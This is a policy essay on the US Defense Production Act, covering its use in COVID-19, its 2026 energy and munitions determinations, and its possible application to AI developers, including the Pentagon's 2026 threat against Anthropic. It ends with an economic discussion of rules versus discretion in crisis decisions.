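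Officials can also take low-risk, reversible steps while they wait for evidence on more disruptive ones. Ordering tests and protective equipment in February 2020 would have done little harm if the epidemic had faded, whereas closing every school would have done a lot. Waiting yields little new information unless someone is collecting it, so more tests would also have made the wait more useful.

Delays continued even when governments had better information. By the autumn of 2020, the UK had far more testing and had already been through one wave, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the governments in London, Cardiff and Belfast again acted too late. The Welsh Government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and began its two-week "firebreak" on 23 October. Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures, and its cases grew more gradually.

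## The Defense Production Act in emergencies

One of the cheaper ways to prepare for an epidemic is to order protective equipment before one is certain. Since 1950, the Defense Production Act has given US presidents a standby power that helps with this. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so that industry could supply the military, and later extended it to natural disasters and other emergencies, as Russell (2025) explained in *Defense Production Act*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

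In 2020 critics accused Donald Trump of refusing to use the Defense Production Act while hospitals ran out of masks, and by late 2026 they were accusing him of using it for pipelines and coal plants. The Act's main powers had barely changed in between, so the wording of the law alone doesn't explain reluctance to use it.

### What the Act permits

Three parts of the Act, called titles, are in force. Each contains different powers with different triggers.

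| Power | What the government can do | What someone must find | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title I, priority ratings | Make a company fill a government order before its other orders | The order is necessary or appropriate for national defence | Departments to which the president has delegated the power |
| Title I, allocation | Control where scarce goods in the civilian market go | The goods are scarce and essential, and meeting defence needs in any other way would cause real hardship in the civilian market | The president |
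| Title III, loans and guarantees | Lend to producers or guarantee their loans | The lending meets conditions in the Act, such as a defence need | The president or a delegated department head |
| Title III, section 303 | Buy goods, promise to buy them, or pay subsidies | The capacity is essential, and industry would not provide it in time without help | The president in person |
| Title VII, surveys | Require companies to supply information | The information is necessary or appropriate for administering the Act | Mainly the Commerce Department |
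| Title VII, voluntary agreements | Let competitors cooperate, with some protection from antitrust law | Conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparations for it | The president, who may delegate the decision |

If a company can't meet all its delivery dates, it must fill orders with a priority rating first. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers. The Act protects the company from damages if filling a rated order makes it late for other customers.

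Section 101(b) of the Defense Production Act applies the hardship test only to controls on the general distribution of a material. An official who puts a rating on an order for aircraft parts therefore doesn't need a presidential finding about the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), presents the test more broadly, as a condition on all of Title I.

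Section 303 has the most demanding procedure. Besides making the finding, the president must notify Congress of the shortfall and needs an act of Congress to spend more than $50 million correcting it. But the president can waive these requirements during a national emergency, or to avert a shortage that would severely impair national defence. The Congressional Research Service notes that presidents have used this waiver fairly regularly.

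None of these triggers is automatic or sets a numerical threshold. A president who wants to act faces few legal obstacles, unlike British ministers in March 2020, whose officials doubted that the need was urgent enough to use the Civil Contingencies Act. Unclear triggers therefore do little to explain American delays.

### The COVID-19 sequence

US officials were already considering using the Act for protective equipment in late February 2020. On 18 March, 47 days after the health secretary, Alex Azar, declared a public health emergency, Trump signed an executive order under Title I. He found that medical resources, including protective equipment and ventilators, met the Act's test for controlling the civilian market, and he delegated that power to Azar.

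The order didn't direct any company to do anything. Later that day, Trump wrote on Twitter that he had signed it only for "a worst case scenario in the future". On 22 March he told reporters that the United States was "not based on nationalizing our business" and mentioned Venezuela as a warning. Two days later, the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, announced that the agency would use the Act to obtain about 60,000 test kits, but FEMA then bought them without using the Act. Trump wrote that he had not needed the Act because "no one has said NO!"

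On 27 March he directed Azar to use the Act to make General Motors accept and prioritise federal contracts for ventilators. The company was already preparing to build them with Ventec, a small ventilator manufacturer, so the order probably did more to speed up the contract than to speed up the engineering. On 8 April HHS, the health department, agreed to pay $489 million for 30,000 ventilators by the end of August.

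The government soon used the act for other goods. On 2 April Trump issued a similar order for respirators from 3M. That month the government also issued an allocation order, which expired in June 2021, to keep scarce protective equipment in the country. Russell identifies it as the only allocation order between 2018 and 2024. The government used Title III money to expand production of test swabs in Maine. For vaccines, it relied heavily on priority ratings, which helped manufacturers obtain scarce materials. In February 2021, the Biden administration announced further ratings to help Pfizer obtain pumps and filtration equipment.

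Trump's public reluctance is best documented for the nine days between his first order and his order to General Motors. It may also have contributed to the delay over the previous 47 days, when some members of Congress were urging him to move faster. But much of that delay came before anyone in government had properly established how short of equipment the country was.

### What the auditors found

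GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) counted more than 100 uses of the Act and related actions for medical supplies from March 2020 to September 2021. The Act was therefore used in the pandemic, but the count includes projects to expand production that agencies funded outside Title III. It also spans 18 months and two administrations, so it can't show whether the first uses came in time.

HHS had little experience with the Act before the pandemic, and the Department of Defense had to provide much of its contracting support. HHS later set up offices to review requests for priority ratings and to manage the expansion of production. In November 2020 GAO recommended that HHS work out how it would use the Act to secure future medical supplies. HHS agreed but still had not worked this out 13 months later, though it had taken several steps by March 2023.

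Agencies also had trouble tracking which contracts carried a priority rating. In July 2021, 16 months after the first orders, the White House budget office created a central way to report them. Until then, Congress could not easily check claims about how much the administration was using the Act.

According to figures from Russell, agencies invested about $964 million under Title III in a category covering the COVID-19 response and public health preparedness. Only $234 million of this was for health resources. The other $730 million supported companies that the pandemic had hurt financially. For example, the Department of Defense used Title III to sustain capacity at a shipbuilder. Preserving military suppliers is a proper use of the Act, but it did not increase the supply of masks to hospitals.

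FEMA set up a voluntary agreement in 2020 so that companies could coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies. Russell reported that it came too late to have a meaningful effect on the response. FEMA officials partly blamed compulsory waiting periods, such as the one for the Attorney General's approval. The Department of Transportation avoids this problem for military transport by keeping two agreements in place, which would give the government access to cargo equipment and refuelling vessels during a mass mobilisation. Voluntary agreements seem to be much more useful when they are negotiated before an emergency.

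Five years after the first orders, agencies still weren't sharing what they had learned. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025) found that FEMA, which coordinates use of the Act across the government, had not collected the Department of Defense's lessons from decades of Title III investments. HHS officials said that they were the first from a civilian agency to request a presidential determination under that title, and that the process was slow and hard to navigate. FEMA agreed to set up a monthly working group.

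In 2009, long before the pandemic, Congress tried to improve coordination by creating the Defense Production Act Committee to advise the president. It also told the president to appoint an executive director, but according to the Congressional Research Service, no president ever did. In 2014 Congress dropped that requirement and narrowed the committee's job mainly to reporting on Title I.

### Why officials held back

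Trump seems to have objected to publicly forcing civilian companies to take government work. He did not oppose the Act as a whole, and throughout his first term the Pentagon used it to put its orders ahead of those of private customers. His remarks about Venezuela suggest an ideological objection, but a priority rating is not close to nationalisation, since the company keeps its factory and gets paid.

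In March 2020, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also argued against using the Act. But companies that received awards during the pandemic generally told GAO that the Act gave them timely access to materials and helped them expand faster than they could have alone. These companies benefited from the Act, so their views don't represent those of customers whose orders had to wait. NCTO's *U.S. Textile Industry Applauds Presidential Determination Granting Access To Key Defense Funding* (2026) describes a "long-fought advocacy effort" by textile manufacturers for Title III money, which succeeded that February. Industry resistance is therefore a plausible explanation for delays in using the Act to compel companies, but not for delays in using it to fund them.

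The fear of disrupting supply had a better basis. A priority rating moves an order ahead of others, so if supply is fixed, each rated order delays someone else's. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, because rated vaccine orders had taken its manufacturer's production slots. Export controls also risk retaliation. When the White House asked 3M to stop exporting respirators in April 2020, the company warned that other countries might do the same and leave the United States with fewer. These risks were good reasons to choose orders carefully and exempt some exports, but not to avoid the Act altogether. An order for ventilators from a car company with idle factories, for example, displaced very little.

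A lack of trained staff probably mattered more than the public debate suggested. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA acknowledged that it might not have had enough properly trained people to manage the Act during the pandemic. Such a shortage can explain the poor records, the slow voluntary agreement and the dependence on Pentagon contracting officers, but not why the president said in public that he preferred not to use the Act.

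Defenders of the administration also argued, correctly, that invoking the Act doesn't create factories. Hardly any of the respirators the government ordered in March had arrived by the end of May, and most of the General Motors ventilators came after the first wave. A more recent example is the administration's plan to use the Act to expand a refinery in Tyler, Texas, which has about 0.41% of US refining capacity. IADC's *Monthly Energy Watch* (2026), a drilling industry newsletter, forecasts that the work will take years and add relatively little fuel.

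But slow production is a reason to activate the Act earlier. If a new production line takes three months to deliver, an order placed in early February produces masks in early May, and one placed in late March produces them in late June. Slow production therefore doesn't justify waiting until a shortage has arrived, even though it excuses a president for failing to end one within weeks.

### Habit at the Pentagon

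The Pentagon uses the Act routinely, in contrast to the hesitation of March 2020. Russell reports that federal agencies placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, or roughly 1,000 a day, nearly all for military goods and services. The total is approximate because the Department of Defense estimated its share from the number of contracts it had awarded.

Pentagon officials don't need much courage to place one of these ratings. A contracting officer adds it to an order as part of normal business, and suppliers expect it. It requires no presidential announcement or claim that an emergency exists, and because newspapers don't report it, nobody can call it an overreaction.

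HHS formally had a similar power. A 2012 executive order had put it in charge of a priority system for health resources. Under that system, it could apparently have rated orders for masks in February 2020, once the Department of Homeland Security had approved the programme. If HHS had been rating orders for years, the General Motors contract might not have needed a presidential order. Because it hadn't, the use of an ordinary purchasing tool came to depend on the president's views on free enterprise.

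The comparison is somewhat unfair to HHS, because arms manufacturers depend on the Pentagon and already make what it buys, whereas HHS was competing with hospitals, states and foreign governments for goods in a civilian market. The Department of Homeland Security, a closer comparison, placed about 1,500 ratings over the same seven years, and FEMA officials said that nearly half were for supplies for recovering from natural disasters. A civilian agency can therefore use Title I in emergencies without a national political dispute, although on a much smaller scale.

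Experience with one power doesn't automatically carry over to another. According to Russell, the Pentagon lacks the expertise to make full use of Title III loans. Companies with rated orders from both the Pentagon and HHS did not always know that they had to pass the rating on to suppliers. Habit explains the quality and speed of execution better than courage does. But the president's own reluctance better explains the nine days in March 2020, because he had made the legal finding and chose not to use it.

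### Expiry and reform

A standby power also has to be in force when someone wants to use it. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950. These provisions have lapsed twice in the past 40 years. The first lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, so during the Gulf War the government had to rely on other laws to give military orders priority.

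The second lapse began when the Act expired on 30 September 2025. It lasted until 12 November, when the president signed a law that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), extended the Act to 30 January 2026. Congress later extended it again, to 30 September 2026. A few provisions never expire, including the one for voluntary agreements.

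The Act did not lapse again that September. A stopgap law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved its expiry date to 11 December 2026, the day government funding also runs out. Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. On 29 November, Aspen Public Radio's *Colorado congressional members make a last push in lame duck session* (2026) reported that Congress still had to deal with the funding deadline. Short extensions keep the Act in force, but they make it harder for an agency to hire specialists or plan multi-year investments.

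The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. Under it, a president could use Title I priority powers only to address one of three events:

- a national emergency that the president has declared;
- a natural disaster that the president has declared under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster relief law;
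- a public health emergency that the health secretary has determined.

These conditions are clearer than "necessary or appropriate", but two of the three depend on the president's declaration. They would only slightly restrain a president determined to use the act, and would add a step that a hesitant president could put off. They may pose a larger risk to routine use. If they applied to everyday military orders, the Pentagon would have to link each programme to a declared emergency, and could lose some of the habit of using Title I that makes it work.

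Other parts of the bill would probably help more. Each agency with powers under the Act would have to submit an annual strategy for using them to the committee's executive director and the manager of the Act's fund. The committee would run a tabletop exercise to work out what resources are needed, and the strategy would include the results. The budget director would become the committee's executive director, filling the post that presidents left empty. The bill would also add public health emergencies to the definition of national defence. Officials other than the president would make the Title III findings, which could speed up the process that HHS found difficult. In exchange, the bill would remove the president's power to waive the requirements and restrict government shareholdings in companies.

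### The complaint of overuse

By 2026 the Trump administration was using the Act often. On 11 June Trump signed a memorandum on munitions, whose production had become a concern during the war with Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes his finding that conditions existed that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense". The memorandum allowed the Pentagon to form voluntary agreements with arms manufacturers. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quotes a Pentagon official who had been working on such an agreement since about September 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had denied that munitions stocks were in crisis two days before the memorandum became public, so the government evidently didn't have to admit to a crisis to use this part of the Act.

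Energy was an even more common subject. In April 2026 Trump issued five determinations under section 303, covering petroleum, natural gas and the electricity grid, among other things. On 22 October he repeated the petroleum finding, this time for the Pentagon. National Law Review's *President Finds Petroleum Capacity Essential to National Defense Under the DPA* notes that the wording was identical to April's and that the memorandum named no projects or amounts. The memorandum also waived the separate determination and notice to Congress usually required for each action.

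Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) calls the Act "a piggy bank of sorts". Republicans in Congress had set aside $1 billion for it in 2025. From this money, the administration offered up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Republican candidates in competitive races appeared at several announcements in October, weeks before the midterm elections. The timing suggests that electoral advantage played a part, but fuel prices were also near record highs for the season, and the Republicans who wrote the funding provision had wanted the money to go to energy projects.

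Both parties have faced this complaint. Some members of Congress had opposed the Biden administration's use of the Act for clean energy. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to turn a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The wording of the April and October findings supports his point about national defence. When the same sentence can justify a determination for one department in spring and another in autumn, it is weak evidence that an emergency exists.

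Presidents invoke the Act often, so they are not reluctant to use it in general. But this is weak evidence that a president would quickly compel civilian companies in the next epidemic, because the munitions and energy measures of 2026 mostly offered money to companies that wanted it or allowed companies to cooperate. Presidents may still be reluctant to force a well-known company to change what it makes, since the company would then oppose them, whereas it would welcome a subsidy. Loose use of the Act for subsidies may also lead Congress to add conditions that slow down compulsory orders as well as subsidies.

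## The Defense Production Act and AI

US officials have used the Defense Production Act once to require something of AI developers. Since then they have threatened to use it on one AI company and reportedly discussed using it on another.

| Date | What officials did | Part of the Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden required developers to report large training runs and safety tests | Title VII, surveys | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
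| February 2026 | The Pentagon threatened to compel the developer Anthropic to supply its Claude models without usage limits | Probably Title I | The Pentagon dropped the threat within days |
| April 2026 | Trump authorised support for manufacturers of electricity grid equipment | Title III, section 303 | Agencies may buy or subsidise the equipment |
| November 2026 | Pentagon leaders reportedly discussed the Act as leverage over the chipmaker Nvidia's choice of chief executive | Title I, by implication | The Pentagon denied the report |

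### The reporting duty of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the Act's survey power to collect information about the most powerful AI models. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. They had to describe their training plans, the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave, and how they protected its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Owners also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ in about 12 days at full speed.

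This trigger was much clearer than the Act's usual test, "necessary or appropriate". A developer could work out whether the duty applied without first deciding whether its model was dangerous. But the duty only required developers to report, and it didn't oblige anyone to act on alarming test results.

Three months later, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the administration was preparing to put the duty into effect. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalised the rule when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

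Trump waited more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that this order, signed on 2 June 2026, encourages developers to give the government early access to new models but does not require it. The survey power is still in the Act, so a later president could restore the reporting duty with another order.

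### The threat against Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all of the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On Tuesday 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and warned that he would invoke the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, infers that Hegseth meant Title I, which is far more coercive than the survey power that Biden had used.

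On the Friday, Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label in procurement law that can exclude a supplier from defence contracts. Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) confirmed that the Pentagon had raised the Act in negotiations but never invoked it.

The two positions are hard to reconcile. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the threat implied the military needed Claude too much to do without it, while the designation treated it as too risky to use. Hegseth also allowed six months to phase Claude out. The Pentagon had reason to worry that a supplier able to veto particular uses could leave the armed forces without a tool in the middle of an operation. But it could have dealt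 with that by letting the contract end and buying from a competitor.

The episode produced no court ruling on the Defense Production Act, because the Pentagon had issued no order under it for a judge to review. Anthropic said it would challenge the designation, but that dispute concerns procurement law and the company's constitutional rights, so even a clear ruling would not settle what the Act permits.

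Congress had a chance to respond to the Anthropic dispute within days. On 4 March the House Committee on Financial Services voted 25 to 16 against an amendment to the Act from Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). The amendment would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to let their high-risk technology be used in ways that could harm US citizens. The committee unanimously approved the wider reform bill the same day, according to the legislative record in wtfvote.us' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Both parties evidently wanted to keep the Act, but they did not agree that the dispute was a reason to restrict it.

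### Grid equipment and Nvidia

One of Trump's five section 303 determinations of April 2026 covered equipment for the electricity grid. It has a stronger legal basis than the threat to Anthropic, because the Act's definition of national defence, quoted by the Mercatus Center, expressly includes energy production. The determination requires nothing of AI developers and will probably help them, because new data centres compete with factories and housing for transformers and grid connections. So far, the Act has done more to speed up AI development than to restrain it.

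The Nvidia episode is much less certain. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, and the board said days later that it did not plan to bring him back. It reinstated him on 23 November after pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance. The Washington Post then reported, citing three unnamed people, that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Act to push the board towards reinstating him. *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, an Attack of the Fanboy article that relays the Post's account, quotes an official who said the government could "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects". That would have reduced the company's profits.

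An unnamed Pentagon official replied that the conversations "never happened". A person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not seen the talks as a threat, and it is unclear whether anyone mentioned the idea to Nvidia. Even if the report is accurate, it shows only that officials considered the Act, not that the Act influenced the board.

The Act gives the government no power to appoint a chief executive. Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* quotes Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, who thought the law did not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts either. The Pentagon could lawfully put its orders first if it really needed more chips, but the reported plan was legally weak because its purpose was to pressure Nvidia's board.

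### What the Act can force an AI company to do

Whether the government can compel an AI company depends on what it demands. The easiest demand to defend is priority for an existing product. If Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve all its customers, the government could use a priority rating to put the Pentagon's requests ahead of other customers'. Rozenshtein notes that the government regularly uses this power for defence purchases, including software.

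It is harder to say whether the government can use the Act to impose new terms of sale. Suppose the Pentagon wants the same Claude model without the contractual ban on certain uses. It could argue that the product has not changed, since the weights are identical. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it does not sell anyone an unrestricted version.

The regulations give Anthropic some help by letting a company reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The government could also rely on the power to allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary or appropriate. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording arguably favours the government, although Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, considers neither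 side's case "a slam dunk". Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so a court would have little past practice to guide it.

The Pentagon would have an even weaker case for ordering Anthropic to change its product, for example by retraining Claude not to refuse certain tasks. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, observes that federal agencies have claimed the power to make companies accept orders for things they do not normally make, but the Act does not clearly grant it. Under the regulations, a company can normally refuse an order for an item it does not supply. The Supreme Court has also grown sceptical of agencies that find sweeping powers in vague statutes.

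General Motors, a car company, was already preparing to make ventilators when the government ordered it to in 2020, so the order left open whether the government could force an unwilling company to start making a new product. Fine Day Radio's *Pentagon Issues Friday Deadline to AI Company Amid Cold War-Era Law Threat* quotes legal experts who called both of the Pentagon's possible demands, for new terms and for a changed model, unprecedented.

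The government has two arguments for forced retraining. First, the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item, which could describe retraining a model. Second, the government would be in a stronger position than the FBI was in 2015 and 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, and a judge in New York refused to read into it a power that Congress had not granted, whereas the Defense Production Act does grant a power to compel. Anthropic could respond that its training choices are a form of expression, and that the First Amendment protects it from having to build a model that reflects values it rejects. Courts have not settled that question.

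### Ordering a developer to stop

In September 2026, Trump said the government could already rein in AI threats with the Defense Production Act and other national security laws (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Experts warned that nobody had tested these laws against the most advanced models.

Title I does not directly allow the government to order a company to stop making or using its own product. The government uses priority ratings to obtain goods it wants. It can also provide money under Title III and collect information through surveys. The Act's powers to prohibit concern investments such as foreign takeovers.

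An official could try to delay a training run indirectly by having the Pentagon place a rated order large enough to fill the developer's servers. But the developer would still have the model and could rent computing capacity elsewhere, and the Pentagon would have to need what it ordered. If it invented the need, a court might reject the order as a pretext. In 2019, the Supreme Court found that the Commerce Department had given a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

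The Act's allocation power offers a better argument. The government rationed aluminium and copper during the Korean War, so a president might try to ration AI chips and direct them away from a dangerous project. However, the Act's hardship test would first require the president to find that the chips were scarce. In an AI emergency, the problem might be an existing model that copies itself or helps criminals break into computer systems. That emergency would not involve a chip shortage, and rationing chips would not switch the model off.

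Unlike a purchase order, a useful order to contain a model would also have to specify whether the developer must halt training, public access or its own internal use, how inspectors would check compliance, and what would end the restriction. Another weakness is that the maximum fine for defying a Title I order is $10,000, which is trivial for a large AI company, although its executives could also face prison.

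When the government wanted to restrict a model, it apparently used a law other than the Defense Production Act. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone who was not a US national. Anthropic disabled them for all customers. The government did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards, but the company considered the bypass minor.

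Export controls worked quickly, but they were also an awkward fit. They restrict foreigners' access, so they would not obviously stop a developer's American staff from using or training a model. The condition for lifting the order was also unclear. White House officials at first told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could circumvent its guardrails, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). No developer could honestly promise that, but the ban still turned out to be temporary.

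The Defense Production Act's provision for voluntary agreements might suit a pause in AI development better than Title I does. If several developers wanted to slow down together, the government could perhaps sponsor an agreement that partly shielded them from antitrust law, provided that conditions posed a direct threat to national defence. This would be a new use of the provision, and the agreement would not bind a developer that refused to join.

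### Whether to amend the Act

Congress could remove much of this uncertainty by adding to the Act a power to halt a dangerous model. Officials would not have to justify a halt using wartime purchasing rules while the danger grew, and developers would know in advance what an order could require. The Act's existing survey power could supply the information needed to decide on a halt, and its protection from damages could be extended to a developer that had to cut off paying customers.

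The events of 2026 are a strong argument against putting such a power in the Defense Production Act. An official who threatens to use the Act to win a contract dispute might also threaten a halt, and the phrase "national defence" is now too broad to prevent it. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Adding a controversial power could therefore endanger the renewal of the Act's ordinary powers. The new power would also lapse whenever Congress missed a renewal deadline, which would make it a poor safeguard. Congress could avoid these problems with a separate statute that has a narrow trigger and prompt court review.

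The reform bill does not create a power to halt AI, and its effect on disputes like Anthropic's is mixed. In June its sponsor, Warren Davidson, also offered it as an amendment to another bill. That amendment, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), deletes "or appropriate" from the test for priority orders, so the president would have to consider an order necessary. Its new requirement for a declared emergency applies only to controls on the civilian market, so it would not affect the Pentagon's everyday ratings.

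However, the amendment would also let agencies waive regulations to buy critical technologies faster. If AI models counted as critical technologies, an agency might waive the rules that let a company reject unfamiliar terms or refuse to supply a product it does not make. Those rules are among Anthropic's best defences. The Commerce Department can already override them, so the amendment might change little in practice, but Congress would be strengthening the Pentagon's position without directly debating whether to do so.

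### Opportunism more than reluctance

Officials have shown little reluctance in dealing with AI companies. Hegseth raised the Act's strongest power in a contract dispute and gave Anthropic three days to respond. In March 2020, by contrast, Trump hesitated to compel anyone even after he had made the legal finding for medical supplies.

Legal uncertainty probably helps explain why the Pentagon never turned its threat into an order. It cannot explain why Hegseth threatened Anthropic, and it may have made the threat more useful. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth only needed Anthropic to believe he might succeed, because a company that defies an order risks criminal penalties before a court has decided whether the order is lawful.

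The Anthropic threat is best described as opportunistic, as are the Nvidia discussions if they took place. In both cases officials already knew what they wanted from a company and looked for a law that might help them get it. The 2023 reporting duty is an exception, because Biden's administration used a modest power roughly as intended, to learn what an industry could do.

These cases are weak evidence of how a president would act in a real AI emergency, because no official has yet had to decide whether to use the Act against a model that the government believed was about to cause a disaster. An official facing that decision would have a law that is due to expire, that no court has applied to AI, and that contains no clear power to stop anything.

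## Deciding in advance: the case for rules and the case for discretion

An official who tried to use the Defense Production Act to stop a dangerous AI model would have to work out what the law allowed while judging the danger. A legislature could instead decide in advance what evidence should lead to what action. Economists call this choice "rules versus discretion" and have debated it for decades, mostly in relation to central banks.

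### Why a well-meaning authority might bind itself

The best-known argument for rules is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which showed that a government can get worse results by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a fixed rule. This can happen even when the government shares the public's aims and knows what its policies will do, so the argument doesn't depend on officials being lazy, ignorant or afraid of blame.

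One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, though, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. Economists call a plan to leave the flood plain unprotected *time-inconsistent*, because the government will no longer want to carry it out once the houses are built. People's behaviour today depends on the policy they expect tomorrow, but the government chooses that policy after the houses are built, so it ignores how the expectation of protection led people to build them.

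Emergency supplies could create the same problem. A hospital that expects the government to hand out masks in every epidemic has less reason to buy its own.

Kydland and Prescott's argument doesn't quite explain why officials act too late, though it is often used that way. They say explicitly that short-sightedness does not cause the problem they describe. An official who fears blame for a false alarm has a simpler problem, *inaction bias*. She waits longer than her own stated aims would justify, and would do so even if nobody had anticipated her decision. The case for binding her to a rule is that everyone, perhaps including her, can predict this delay before the crisis.

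### What the authors of a rule cannot know

Legal scholars make a related distinction between rules and standards, which Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas whoever applies a standard decides what it requires afterwards. For example, the 2023 duty to report AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations was a rule, while WHO's test of whether an outbreak is "extraordinary" is a standard. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question, so a rule can contain many exceptions as long as lawmakers write them beforehand.

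Writing a good rule takes work, which is most worthwhile when the same situation arises often. Tax authorities deal with millions of similar returns, but a country may face a severe pandemic only a few times in a century. This favours standards for crises. But officials have to interpret a standard during the crisis, when a week of legal argument can do great harm.

Rules also cover some cases they should not and miss some that they should cover. Lohmann (2003) explains in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that better drafting can't fully solve this, because economists' models regularly turn out to be wrong and events such as the reunification of Germany change the economy in ways nobody had allowed for. Health officials had similar trouble in 2009, when swine flu was milder than their plans assumed. Orphanides (1999) likewise found that when discretion gives central banks useful flexibility,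 a rule is better only in some circumstances.

### Weighing bias against knowledge

The running example can show what those circumstances are. There are 20 crises over 1,000 periods. The warning system detects 16 of them, misses 4, and raises 98 false alarms. Acting costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 20 units if a crisis is coming.

| Who decides | Activations | Crises without a response | Total cost | Cost per period |
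|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule to act on every alarm | 16 + 98 = 114 | 4 | 114 × 1 + 4 × 20 = 194 | 0.194 |
| An unbiased official who can spot half the false alarms | 16 + 49 = 65 | 4 | 65 × 1 + 4 × 20 = 145 | 0.145 |
| An official who needs 30% confidence | 0 | 20 | 20 × 20 = 400 | 0.40 |

The unbiased official does better than the rule because she avoids 49 pointless activations. The official who acts only if the chance of a crisis is at least 30% never acts, since the chance is only 14% after an alarm.

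Better information doesn't necessarily offset an official's bias. If the biased official could also spot half the false alarms, the chance of a crisis after each remaining alarm would be 16/65, or about 25%, which is still too low for her to act. She wouldn't act on the remaining alarms until she could recognise 61 of the 98 false ones. At that point the total cost would fall to 133, so a very well-informed official can do better than the rule despite a strong bias.

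The unbiased official would also lose her advantage if she dismissed 3 of the 16 true alarms as well as the 49 false ones. The total cost would then be 62 + 140 = 202, slightly higher than under the rule.

A legislature usually has to choose between a rule and discretion without knowing who will be in office. Compared with the rule, discretion saves 49 units under the unbiased official and loses 206 under the biased one. The rule is therefore better if the chance of getting the biased official is more than 49/255, or about 19%. A less reliable warning system or a more expensive response would strengthen the case for discretion.

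### Minimum responses and escape clauses

A legislature can also limit an official's choices without removing them all. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out how much freedom to leave someone who is well informed but biased. Their main example is a person who plans to save but will be tempted to spend. She divides her resources between present spending, c, and savings, k. Before she spends, she learns θ, a number for how valuable spending is at that moment, which nobody else can check. Her plan is to maximise

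θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W measure the benefits of spending and saving. When the time comes, she actually maximises

θU(c) + βW(k),

where β is less than 1. The lower β is, the stronger the temptation.

Amador and colleagues proved that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. At the highest values of θ, the saver's need to spend now, she wants to spend more than any possible circumstances would justify, so letting her do so has no benefit. The minimum should be higher when temptation is stronger, which means when β, the weight she gives the future relative to the present, is lower. If θ can take only two values, one twice the other, and β is a half or less, the best arrangement gives her no choice.

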